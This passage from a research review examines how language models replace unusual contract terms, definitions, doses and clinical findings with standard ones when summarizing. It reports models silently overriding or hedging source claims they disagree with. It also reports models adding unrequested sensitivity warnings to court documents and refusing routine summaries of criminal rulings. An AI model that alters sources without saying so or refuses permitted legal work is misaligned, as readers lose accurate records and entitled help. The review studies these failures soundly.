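| Tulu-3 8B (final) | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% |

The instruction improved ten models. The researchers say it made five worse, but their figures show four declines and one model with no change. Claude's average combines very different results by topic. Its rate rose from 64.3% to 91.3% on mathematics but only from 25.2% to 39.7% on stereotypes. That is encouraging for contracts, where most unusual terms are harmless.

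The instruction made Gemma-3 12B less faithful when it summarized documents that asserted stereotypes. Without the instruction, the model often repeated the claim and added a separate note of disagreement, which counts as faithful. The instruction forbade these notes as well as corrections. The notes disappeared, but the model didn't reliably repeat the claim without them, and its faithfulness on these documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

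A better instruction would tell the model to give the source's wording or value first and put any doubt in a separate, labeled note. The note would help someone catch the 4.5 mg in the clinic letter if it is a typing error, and the record would still be correct if the dose is deliberate. This form of disclosure follows from the Gemma result, but Zahraei and colleagues did not test an instruction that asks for it.

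Notes become a problem if models add them too freely. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested five open models on passages from Swiss criminal rulings. Gemma 4 31B added an unrequested warning about the sensitive content to 26.5% of its translations and 8.2% of its summaries. Court staff handle such material every day, so the warnings distract them and can seem like attempts to influence their view of the case. A useful note would flag a particular value or passage as doubtful and not mention how disturbing the content is.

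### Retraining and steering

Since the choice of pairs determines what DPO teaches, different pairs should reduce the problem. Zahraei and colleagues retrained Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't measure whether retraining made the model less safe or less capable.

They also searched Gemma-3 27B's internal activity for a pattern that distinguished opposing documents from confirming ones. One direction in the model's internal representation accounted for most of the difference. One end of it was linked to words such as "according", and the other to words such as "despite" and "unfortunately".

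Removing this direction made 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries faithful and 1 of 18 faithful summaries unfaithful, but the researchers had hand-picked these 30 cases. In a separate test on 100 documents, steering the model along a similar direction raised its faithfulness rate from 76% to 93%. The benefit fell sharply when the steering was about twice as strong as the best setting. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial chatbots don't have.

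### Softening in real posts

The errors were milder outside the artificial documents. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words each. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly because they hedged. Only 2 of all 4,592 responses, with and without reasoning, silently inverted a claim. The researchers suggest that claims in informal posts are less forceful, so models soften them instead of reversing them. Here reasoning helped, reducing the average unfaithful share from 41% to 31%.

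The researchers treat these rates as a minimum for how often models override sources that conflict with their training. But they did not test accurate versions of the posts for comparison. A model might also write "claims" when summarizing a true post by an anonymous author, and that can be a fair description. Hedging would do harm in a contract summary, however, because saying that the agreement "purports to" allow 10 business days casts doubt on a valid term.

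### From false claims to unusual terms and doses

The opposing documents in FaithConflict make false or contested claims. A cure period of 10 business days is different, because the parties chose it and there is no fact for the model to correct. The near-zero gap on subjective questions suggests that post-training would not lead a model to change such a term, but those questions usually have no single expected answer. With a cure period, a model can assign a high probability to 30 days without treating 10 as an error, and FaithConflict contains no documents that test this case.

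An unusual dose may come closer to the tested case, especially if it is high. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in ClashEval was 30 mg, so a letter in which a specialist deliberately prescribes 45 mg could look dangerous to a model. Low-dose naltrexone is less alarming, though a model might still treat 4.5 mg as a mistake. Models don't always correct a claim because it looks dangerous, since those tested by Mo and colleagues accepted trial reports in which heroin was the treatment.

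The Swiss rulings are the closest legal evidence, because they are real documents containing material that safety training teaches models to avoid. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B refused to write 14.7% of the summaries and Llama 3.3 70B refused 7.2%, while the other three models refused none. These rates come from the 100 most severe passages in a pool of 648, so refusals would be far less common in routine work. The researchers also tried to measure whether models softened the content, but the three models used to score the summaries didn't agree consistently enough to give a usable result, so the study can't show how often models altered the content without saying so.

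Telling a model about the legal setting has had inconsistent effects on refusals, which are visible when they occur. One sentence identifying the court halved Llama's refusals on a sample of difficult requests, but *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that invoking legal authority made small models refuse more often.

The FaithConflict results also come from models that have since been replaced. Zahraei and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in their tests of other output formats but excluded both because the outputs were unusable.

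The Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could run the paired test on contracts and clinic letters using each model's checkpoints from before and after DPO. If preference training causes normalization, the post-DPO checkpoints should change unusual details to standard ones much more often. The letters should include unusually low doses as well as unusually high ones. If DPO increased changes only to the high doses, the likely cause would be training to avoid harm. If it increased changes to both, a better explanation would be a general tendency to correct whatever looks wrong.

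## Evidence from contracts and other legal documents

Contracts are useful for studying normalization because lawyers reuse the same clauses and anyone can look up their usual wording. Most experiments on contracts test tasks related to summarizing, such as predicting a missing clause, applying a defined term or finding an error. Each task isolates one way a summary could replace an unusual term with the standard one.

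### Predicting a hidden clause

Arbel and Hoffman tested how well models and people could predict hidden terms in three contracts from court files. For each contract, the test offered four possible outcomes of a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The six models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right 88% of the time. The 48 lawyers and judges averaged 59% and the 465 lay readers 55%, a difference that could be due to chance.

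A second test used only the models and covered 119 commercial contracts, most from 2026 filings with the US securities regulator. Another model then sorted the hidden clauses by whether they matched the market or legal default or departed from it.

| Test of the six models | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three contracts, one clause hidden in each | 88% |
| Same three, but showing only the title | 68% |
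| Same three, rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |
| 119 contracts, all hidden clauses | 87.4% |
| 119 contracts, clause matched the default | 93.6% |
| 119 contracts, clause reversed the default | 59.8% |

The error rate was about six times as high for clauses that reversed the default as for the others. If every clause fell into one of the two groups, the last three percentages imply that about 22 of the 119 clauses reversed the default and that these produced nearly 60% of the errors.

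Arbel and Hoffman call this split only suggestive, because even experts might sort the clauses differently. The comparison is also unpaired. The two groups contain different clauses from different contracts, so the unusual ones may be harder to predict for reasons besides being unusual. The researchers did not report how many of the wrong answers gave the default.

The five contracts that every model got wrong offer some indirect evidence. The sorting model judged that all five clauses reversed a convention. One let a licensee pass its rights to any third party without asking the licensor. On two of the five contracts, all six models chose the same wrong answer. Six models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree about once in 243 attempts. A shared default could have led them to the same answer, but so could a misleading passage elsewhere in the contract.

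The models did more than recite standard terms, which would have scored close to zero on the reversed clauses. In one of the three original contracts, a talent agency kept its commission even if the artist's show never took place. Models given only the title did barely better than chance on that clause, while the leading models got it right more than 90% of the time when given the rest of the contract. Accuracy was also lower where parties usually negotiate more, falling from 98% for promissory notes, which follow templates, to 61% for indemnification provisions.

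All these figures measure how strongly models favor the default when the clause is absent. The 40% error rate therefore indicates how often a model is likely to be wrong if it can't read the clause, overlooks it or never receives it, not how often summaries change unusual terms.

Researchers could run a direct test on the same contracts by restoring each hidden clause, asking a model for a summary and comparing the changes in the two groups. They would need more contracts, though, because a model that changes 2% of unusual clauses would probably change none of the 22.

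### A supply contract for plastic bottles

In one of the three original contracts, the customary term misled lawyers more than lay readers. Milo's Tea Company had agreed to buy all the plastic containers of certain types it needed from the manufacturer CKS Packaging. In the dispute that Arbel and Hoffman invented, Milo's says it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes them and stores them for several months, and then Milo's refuses to take them.

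The hidden clause let CKS charge for stock it held because of "a purchase order or forecast", so Milo's had to pay. Most of the lawyers who got this wrong answered that CKS could recover money only for signed purchase orders. Arbel and Hoffman think that was a sensible guess and very likely the usual arrangement in the industry. They conclude that legal training led the lawyers to give the standard term rather than the one in this contract.

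The models answered correctly in 84 of 120 runs, about as often as lay readers, and did no worse when given only the contract's title and the dispute. They therefore seem to have defaulted to payment for forecasts, whereas the lawyers expected payment only for purchase orders. If experts and models differ on what is usual, anyone testing summaries has to establish market practice independently rather than infer it from either group's mistakes.

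A follow-up question asked what price CKS could charge. The clause let CKS choose between the current market price and the cost of raw materials plus storage. Of the 84 runs that had answered the main question correctly, none got this right, and 81 chose the price listed in the contract's first section. Because that price was in the contract, the error isn't clear evidence of a default learned in training, although a listed price is also the most ordinary basis for an invoice. The 30-day cure period may similarly have come from a nearby payment clause.

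### When the definition is in another passage

In practice, a model can receive only part of a contract even when nobody has hidden any of it. Many legal tools divide a contract into passages, compare each one with the user's question and send the model only the closest matches. This method, called retrieval, saves time and money on long documents. But contracts often define their terms once, near the beginning, and rely on those definitions throughout.

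Suppose the supply contract with the 10-business-day cure period defines "Notice" on page 2 as a letter that a courier delivers to the supplier's registered office. The termination clause, on page 30, lets the customer end the contract if the supplier fails to fix a breach within 10 business days of Notice. A user asks when the customer can terminate. The tool retrieves the termination clause because it closely matches the question. The definition is about couriers and offices, so it ranks low and the tool doesn't pass it to the model. The model writes that the supplier has 10 business days from being told of the breach.

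Now suppose the customer emails the supplier on Monday, March 2, 2026, and the courier's letter arrives on Monday, March 16.

| Basis for the deadline | Cure period starts | Cure period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Termination clause with the usual meaning of "notice" | March 2 | March 16 |
| Termination clause with the contract's definition | March 16 | March 30 |

A customer who relied on the summary might terminate on March 17, one day into the supplier's cure period. The summary misstates the contract by replacing a special meaning with the ordinary one. Comparing the summary with the passage retrieved for the model would not reveal the error, because the two agree and the number of days is correct.

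Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied this problem with questions whose answers depend on a definition. They first tested whether models follow an unusual definition when given one. On 1,244 general items that give a word a new meaning, GPT-6-Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-Terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. When the researchers removed the definition, both GPT models used the familiar meaning about 98% of the time.

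These items suggest that a strong model seldom overrides a definition in the text it is given, although they were not contracts. The greater danger is that the text omits the definition. When Wu and Xiao ran retrieval on real commercial contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

One of those contracts, a distribution agreement, uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. The question was whether this duty covers a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6-Terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition. The reporting clause doesn't suggest that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning, so even a careful reader of that clause alone could make the same mistake.

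### Familiar words and invented ones

A missing definition could cause errors on its own. To test whether a familiar meaning causes more, Wu and Xiao wrote texts for a fictional trading desk and a fictional restaurant group. The terms included common words with new meanings, invented words, and common words with their usual meanings. The table shows how often two models answered incorrectly without the definitions.

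| Type of term | GPT-6-Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

In the first two rows, the model lacks the definition, but only the common words have a familiar meaning it can use instead. GPT-6-Astra made nearly three times as many errors on common words with new meanings as on invented words. The rows use different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a familiar default causes errors beyond those caused by missing information.

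Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash the same questions again did little to expose its mistakes. It answered 229 of 761 questions incorrectly, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in ten further attempts. Taking the majority answer left 65% of its errors on redefined words uncorrected. Its stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about those words no better than chance.

Checking answers with a second model may not help much either. DeepSeek also got 78% of the questions GPT-6-Astra missed wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. Arbel and Hoffman found that the six models they tested tended to fail on the same contracts.

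Supplying a term's definition works better, but only if the definition comes from the document. Giving DeepSeek the original definitions raised its accuracy on the fictional texts from 70% to 97%. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of each term without seeing the source, its accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong.

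Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. On 1,500 contract questions, adding the definitions raised GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. A definition may refer to an exhibit or another clause that is also needed to answer the question. In one case, the necessary exhibit was blacked out in the public copy.

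Some questions were also defective. Models wrote most of the questions and answers, and when one of the researchers checked nine of the contract questions, he found six that were invalid or lacked support in the source. He had chosen mostly questions on which two checking models disagreed, so the overall share of defective questions is probably lower. On a separate set of 671 contract questions that depended more directly on definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%.

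Context-aware decoding, which gives a document more weight relative to the model's prior, can't restore a definition that is missing from the retrieved passages. When Qwen2.5-14B had only those passages, the method lowered its accuracy from 74.7% to 71.9%. In another retrieval test, adding the definition of every defined term that appeared raised accuracy from 82.1% to 88.2%.

### Noticing altered clauses

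A model that has the full contract may still fail to notice that something in it is unusual. *Better Call CLAUSE* tests the related ability to find flaws in a contract. The researchers used a language model to plant flaws in real contracts, producing over 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural faults and inconsistencies. Each type came in two forms, one that conflicted with the law and one that conflicted with the rest of the contract.

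The study tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. The simplest task was to decide whether a contract contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered commercial contracts, but its overall accuracy was only about 48% and its precision about 49%. These figures imply that it also flagged around 95% of the contracts with no planted flaw.

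Some of those alarms may have been justified, because real contracts contain mistakes. But a warning on nearly every contract doesn't help a lawyer find the one unusual term. GPT-4o-mini raised fewer alarms but was no more useful. It flagged only about half of the altered contracts, and its overall accuracy was around a third. When the models had to name the law that a flaw violated, even the best one was right less than 14% of the time.

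This is only loosely related to normalization, because the planted flaws are errors, whereas an atypical term is deliberate. Detecting an unusual term is also a separate ability from preserving it. A model might copy a 10-day cure period exactly without detecting that it is short, or detect that it is unusual and change it to 30 days for that reason.

When a contract leaves out a common clause, a summary has no wording to copy. *Better Call CLAUSE* cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, an American construction dispute that didn't involve AI. The contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits), and the resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract fee. Construction contracts now often include such a waiver, so a model summarizing one without it might write that the parties had waived these damages. Shortening can't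 explain that kind of error, because the summary adds a term the contract doesn't contain. The same is true when a summary adds the usual patent exclusion to an indemnity that leaves it out.

### Finding rare clauses

In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find a clause when asked for it. They gave 19 models from around mid-2025 the full text of 102 commercial contracts and asked about 41 types of clause. The models had to copy out the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". About 30% of the 4,128 questions had an answer in the contract.

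When a relevant clause existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly replied that there was none 1.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for the two GPT 4.1 models. The worst open model, a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, did so 31% of the time. Gemma 3 4B never made this error, but its overall score was only 0.19 out of 1 because so much of what it returned was wrong or incomplete.

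Common clauses were much easier to find than rare ones. GPT 4.1 mini scored about 0.9 on the governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. An answer failed unless it included all of the wording that experts had marked, so the model could score near zero even if it found parts of a clause. The researchers also note that some of the difficult clauses were longer or more complex, as well as less common.

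When a tool wrongly reports "no related clause", the error is an omission, but it can have the same effect as normalization. Suppose a contract caps the supplier's liability at the annual fee, except for breaches of confidentiality, which have no cap. If a tool reports the cap and says it found no clause on uncapped liability, the reader will conclude that the ordinary cap covers everything, even though the tool changed no figures.

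Liu and colleagues did not count how often a model returned a more common clause instead of the right one, so their results can't show a bias toward standard terms. The results do show that average accuracy may hide poor performance on the clauses a reader most needs to know about.

### Assumptions that the contract doesn't state

Lawyers routinely read contracts with ordinary assumptions in mind, and a model may include those assumptions in a summary as if they were terms. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examined this tendency using ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each item pairs contract text with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

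The original labels reflect how a lawyer would normally read the text. The researchers relabeled 400 items by strict logic, counting a statement as supported only if it must be true whenever the text is true. This changed 109 labels, 71 of them from "supported" to "neither".

One clause lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The accompanying statement is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The wordings are similar, but the clause doesn't specify where the purpose is recorded, so the parties might have agreed on it in an email. Many confidentiality agreements do state the purpose, so a summary that used the second wording would add a common feature that this text doesn't contain.

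When given a plain request, all five models often treated unsupported statements as supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this error on 20.3% of all items and the reverse error on 2.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rates were closer, at 12.1% and 9.8%. The two error rates aren't exactly comparable because the dataset doesn't contain equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements.

Claude made the error less often, on 8.9% of items, when it first had to translate the text and the statement into formal logic. That step forces a model to write out its assumptions, although models sometimes reported a logical result without doing the required reasoning.

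This experiment tests logic, not drift toward a default. An unstated assumption can be unusual, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether the models' assumptions matched standard contracts. Strict logic is also a demanding standard for legal work. The two people who labeled the items disagreed on 19% of them, mostly about whether the text gave enough support. A lawyer might reasonably accept some inferences that strict logic rejects, but a summary should still distinguish the contract's own terms from those a reader has inferred.

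### Two assessments of contract summaries

Few studies compare a summary with its contract clause by clause. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, published an early comparison, *Something Else to Not Use AI For* (2024), on LegalSifter's company blog. He gave ChatGPT one long sentence of a consultant's promises and asked for a version that business people would find easier to understand.

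In the original contract, the consultant's work "will materially conform to the Specifications" for a year. The GPT-4 version of ChatGPT wrote in its summary that the work "will meet the agreed-upon requirements" for that year. Without "materially", a trivial defect that the contract would allow looks like a breach. In a promise about lawsuits, the contract ruled out only litigation that would have a "material adverse impact" on the consultant's performance, but the same summary ruled out any legal issue that would affect it.

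The older GPT-3.5 version lost more detail than the GPT-4 version. The consultant had promised that, to the best of its knowledge, the client's use of the work would not infringe anyone's rights. GPT-3.5 turned this into a guarantee, while GPT-4 kept the qualification by writing that the consultant "believes" there would be no infringement.

It's doubtful that these lost qualifiers count as normalization. A promise to conform "materially" is common in service contracts, so the summary may have replaced the contractual default with a simpler everyday promise. One sentence and two old models can't show how often this happens, but here the loss of a single adverb changed what the consultant had promised.

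Adams also objects to summaries written by people. He argues that everything in a contract matters and that changing its words can change its effect, so he prefers an outline that directs the reader to each clause.

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen describes a more favorable assessment on its blog. In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Samuel Becher, also a law professor, had models simplify consumer contracts and privacy policies. The simplified versions were 49% shorter, and a text that had required a college education became readable for a fifth grader. The models kept most of the essential information but sometimes misreported legal terms or presented information misleadingly.

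Arbel and Becher conclude that such tools can't replace a lawyer but can help with everyday transactions in which nobody would hire one. Without the tools, people in those transactions usually don't read the contract at all. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study of 48,154 people shopping for software online, of whom only one or two in a thousand opened the license.

The two assessments are compatible because they concern different readers and contracts. Consumer contracts consist largely of standard terms, so a summary that leaned toward the default would usually be right. Good average results on consumer contracts are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a summary of a negotiated supply agreement would be. A mostly accurate summary helps a consumer who would otherwise have read nothing, but it may leave a lawyer who would have read the clause worse off.

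### Evidence from legal disputes

Court files could show whether these errors cause harm outside experiments. The well-known invented citations in lawyers' filings are a different kind of error, because an invented case has no original wording for a model to standardize.

*LaPaglia v. Valve*, a case in a California federal court, comes somewhat closer. In April 2025 a party asked the court to set aside an arbitration award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write parts of it. According to Arbel and Hoffman, the court dismissed the request in December 2025 on jurisdictional grounds without deciding whether the allegation was true. The allegation concerned who wrote the award, not a misstated contract term, so the case is not a confirmed example of normalization.

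A court file could confirm that an AI summary replaced an unusual term with a standard one only if it contained the original clause, the summary that someone relied on, and evidence of the usual term in that trade. Contract disputes normally depend on the signed agreement, so the summary may never become evidence. If a company missed a deadline because of a faulty summary, the record could show the missed deadline but not its cause.

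## Evidence from clinical notes and medical summaries

Readers can check a contract summary against the signed agreement, but a medical consultation often leaves no equivalent document. If the clinic deletes the recording, the note becomes the only account of what the doctor and patient said, and later clinicians rely on it when they prescribe.

Researchers have compared well over a thousand AI-written notes and summaries with the transcripts and reports they were based on. Nearly all of these studies classify errors by type, such as omission or invention, but don't record whether a wrong value was the usual one. Some studies publish individual examples, which include errors that replaced an unusual detail with a standard one and errors that did the reverse.

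### Following a weekly dose into the record

In this invented consultation, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week. The patient reports no cough, but the doctor finds a swollen left knee and suspects an infection in the joint. An AI scribe transcribes the recording and drafts a note, which the doctor signs. Months later, another program summarizes the note in a letter to a specialist.

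Each step can change a detail. The speech recognizer might miss the word "no" before "cough". The model drafting the note might confuse the left knee with the right or get the drug's frequency wrong. The program writing the letter might shorten "possible joint infection" to "joint infection".

| Detail | In the consultation | Possible error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Methotrexate 15 mg once a week | 15 mg once a day | Toward the usual schedule for tablets |
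| Side | Swollen left knee | Swollen right knee | None, because neither knee is the usual one |
| Negative finding | No cough | Cough | Away from the normal finding |
| Diagnosis | Possible joint infection | Joint infection | Unclear, though the doubt disappears |

The dose error is the most dangerous. Taking 15 mg of methotrexate daily instead of weekly comes to 105 mg a week, seven times the intended amount, which can be fatal. Prescribers, pharmacists and patients were all making this mistake long before AI scribes existed, and medication-safety organizations have repeatedly warned about it. Since people take most tablets every day, the human error also replaces an unusual schedule with the usual one.

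A model's default is harder to predict because tablets are usually taken daily, but methotrexate for arthritis is usually weekly. A model that has learned enough about the drug should favor "weekly", but this could also hide a doctor's mistake. If the doctor wrongly said "daily" and the model wrote "weekly" without flagging the change, the note would look safe even though the patient had been given a dangerous instruction.

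The risk is probably greater when nobody states the frequency. A doctor might say only "carry on with the methotrexate, 15 milligrams", but the note has a field for frequency. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) tested a prompt that asked for each medicine's dose, frequency and purpose. The prompt also told the model to write "not mentioned" where the transcript had no information, which gives the model an alternative to guessing.

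Fox and colleagues found that commercial scribes sometimes supplied a name or sex that the recording had left unclear. One patient whose name was inaudible appeared in the note as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

### How often notes contain errors

The reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, in which the rate of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates probably vary partly because researchers count different things, as four evaluations illustrate.

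In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to summarize each note without adding anything, and two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's were free of errors. Most of GPT-4's errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7.

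Asgari and colleagues generated 450 notes from recorded practice consultations with actors as patients. Fifty doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) studied reports of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. They trained small models on 1,900 German reports and had radiologists check the summaries that four of the models wrote for another 100 reports.

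Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were recorded, simulated or written for research, so none involved a real patient. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one. A third model settled disagreements.

| Study | What the reviewers checked | Result |
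|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 100 GPT-4 summaries | 10% had an inaccuracy, 42% an invention and 47% an omission |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences in notes | 1.47% had unsupported content |
| Eminovic and colleagues | 100 summaries from each of four models | 23% to 25% had an invention |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes | 31.3% had at least one verified error |

The 1.47% rate looks far lower than the others because it is a share of sentences. The notes averaged 29 sentences each, so the 191 faulty sentences could have affected up to 42% of the notes.

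The reviewers' standard affects the error rate as much as the unit does. Fox and colleagues had the same model judge 1,295 of the suspected errors under two sets of instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a suspected error whenever the note was defensible, and 79% when told to confirm anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%.

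The 31.3% comes from a strict standard. Two clinicians who judged samples without knowing the models' verdicts upheld 32 of 33 verified errors, but they also thought all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were real. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so their figures don't show whether AI scribes make more mistakes than clinicians. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a human-written note contains at least one error and four omissions on average.

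Prompts also affect the error rate. In one comparison, Asgari and colleagues revised the prompt to require the model to preserve quantities, list important negative findings and mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. Across 25 notes, major inventions fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10.

The notes got much worse when the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. Major inventions rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Breaking a task into separate judgments had helped models describe unstudied research questions plainly, so the benefit evidently depends on the task.

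### Wrong doses and drugs

Fox and colleagues verified 37 of 115 suspected errors in doses and measurements, a higher rate than for any other type of error. A number is either right or wrong, so the models used in the review had little basis for accepting an incorrect one.

The published examples don't show a consistent drift toward the usual value. In one consultation, the doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and called it "the full dose". The note halved this to 500 mg up to four times a day. The doctor's instruction was the usual full adult dose, so this error moved away from the usual value.

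Another patient remembered a result of about 7.7% on HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar control, but the note gave 7.0%. The model may have produced 7.0% because it is a rounder number and a common treatment target, or the software may have lost the final digit and filled the gap with a zero. One example isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The evidence from drug substitutions is just as mixed. One patient took ibuprofen, a very common choice, for menstrual cramps, but the medication list contained nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another case, Cetraben, a moisturizing cream, became cetirizine, a widely used allergy tablet. The second change could be a move toward a more familiar name, but the scribe worked from audio and the two names begin with similar sounds, so it may have been a speech-recognition error.

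*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports a related problem at hospitals in Taiwan with a tool that prepared notes for nurses changing shifts. The model sometimes generated an "average body temperature" that was not in the patient's record. If "average" meant the normal temperature for a healthy person, the model was filling a gap with a standard value. It could also have been calculating a mean from several readings, which would be a different mistake.

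The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to check every note, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable. The system now displays vital signs directly from the record. They kept using the model for narrative material, such as abnormal findings in radiology reports, where it seemed more reliable.

### Abnormal findings that become normal

Most test and examination results in a typical record are normal, and clinicians often describe them in stock phrases. A model might therefore write "no abnormality" where the source describes one. Several studies contain examples of this error, but also of the reverse, in which the model reports an abnormality where the source describes none.

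In one of the emergency summaries, GPT-4 reported a CT scan of the pelvis as normal when it was not. In another, it reported a normal HINTS exam as abnormal. This exam is a set of eye-movement tests that help distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem in a dizzy patient.

One error in each direction doesn't rule out a bias toward normal findings, because normal findings offer many more opportunities for error. Suppose a set of notes contains 900 normal findings and 100 abnormal ones. An unbiased model that reversed 2% of each would change 18 normal findings to abnormal and only two abnormal findings to normal. A model that made equal numbers of each error would be reversing abnormal findings at nine times the rate of normal ones. Williams and colleagues don't report how many findings of each kind the notes contained, so their two examples can't show whether there was a bias.

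The most common omission in GPT-4's summaries was an abnormal examination finding, such as a heart murmur or a cut (13 cases). Leaving out a murmur can make a patient's heart seem normal. But the reviewers checked only whether summaries included abnormal findings, so a model that dropped normal findings just as often would have produced the same result.

Asgari and colleagues classed 56 of their 191 faulty sentences as negations. In one, the patient had described tiredness and feeling hot, but the note stated that there were no other significant symptoms, which made the record look more normal than the patient's account. The published categories don't separate this kind of error from the opposite kind, in which a patient denies a symptom and the note reports it, so it is unclear from the 56 cases which kind was more common.

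The commercial scribes made similar errors. Fox and colleagues verified 16 findings in which a note wrongly recorded no swelling or redness. One patient reported inflamed knees, and the doctor confirmed swelling and redness on examination, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. The 16 findings came from four consultations and include repeated detections of the same error.

In another ten findings, also from four consultations, urgent warnings became routine advice. In one, the doctor told a patient to get in touch urgently after any sudden weight gain, but the note put this with the instructions for booking an ordinary appointment. Follow-up by routine appointment is much more common than an urgent call, so this is a plausible case of normalization with serious consequences.

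During one thrombectomy, bleeding occurred and stopped by itself. All four models that summarized the report omitted the bleeding and wrote that there had been no complication. The published example shows the radiologist's own summary instead of the detailed findings the models received, so the bleeding may have been less obvious in those findings.

Training could have made the models more likely to use the phrase. They were trained on 1,900 summaries by radiologists, which were supposed to say whether the procedure had complications. If most of those summaries said there were none, the models would have learned to produce that wording. Eminovic and colleagues did not test this explanation.

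The models were poor at reporting unusual events in general. Of the 100 test reports, 53 contained important additional information, such as a complication or difficulty reaching the artery. Each model summarized this information completely and correctly for between four and ten of those 53 reports. The summaries sometimes made a case sound worse than it was, too, and one described a successful procedure as unsuccessful.

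### Left and right

Of the 114 invented details in the thrombectomy summaries, 51 gave the wrong side of the brain and 35 gave the wrong artery. When a summary included the side, it was correct between 70% and 79% of the time.

Errors about the side of a stroke matter because a later doctor might order a scan or treatment for the wrong artery. But they are poor evidence that AI turns unusual details into standard ones, because strokes are common on both sides and neither side is a strong default.

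Eminovic and colleagues didn't report how often left became right and how often right became left. Even if one error was more common, the reason might be that the hospital's reports mention one side more often. The researchers suggest that models combine side and vessel names incorrectly because the reports repeat them so often. This is similar to copying the 30 days in a contract from a neighboring payment clause.

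All four models had around 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. Confusion between left and right was rare in the audit of commercial scribes, where reviewers confirmed only four instances. That audit covered general consultations, which probably mention left or right less often than reports on brain arteries do.

### Plans and possibilities that become facts

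Doctors often discuss possible next steps, but notes mainly describe what has already happened. Fox and colleagues found 32 cases, counting repeated detections, in which a note recorded a planned investigation as already done. One doctor wanted the reception desk to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the note recorded it as done at the clinic that day. Another note turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.

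The verified counts may understate how common these errors are. Under the strict standard, the reviewing models confirmed only 4.5% of suspected cases in this category, the lowest share of any category. It often takes judgment to tell whether a phrase such as "we'll do an ECG" describes a plan or current care, and the reviewers had instructions to give the note the benefit of the doubt.

Notes record completed tests more often than planned ones, so a model's tendency to write the more common entry could contribute to the error. But a model could also make the error by dropping words such as "might" and "if" while shortening the conversation.

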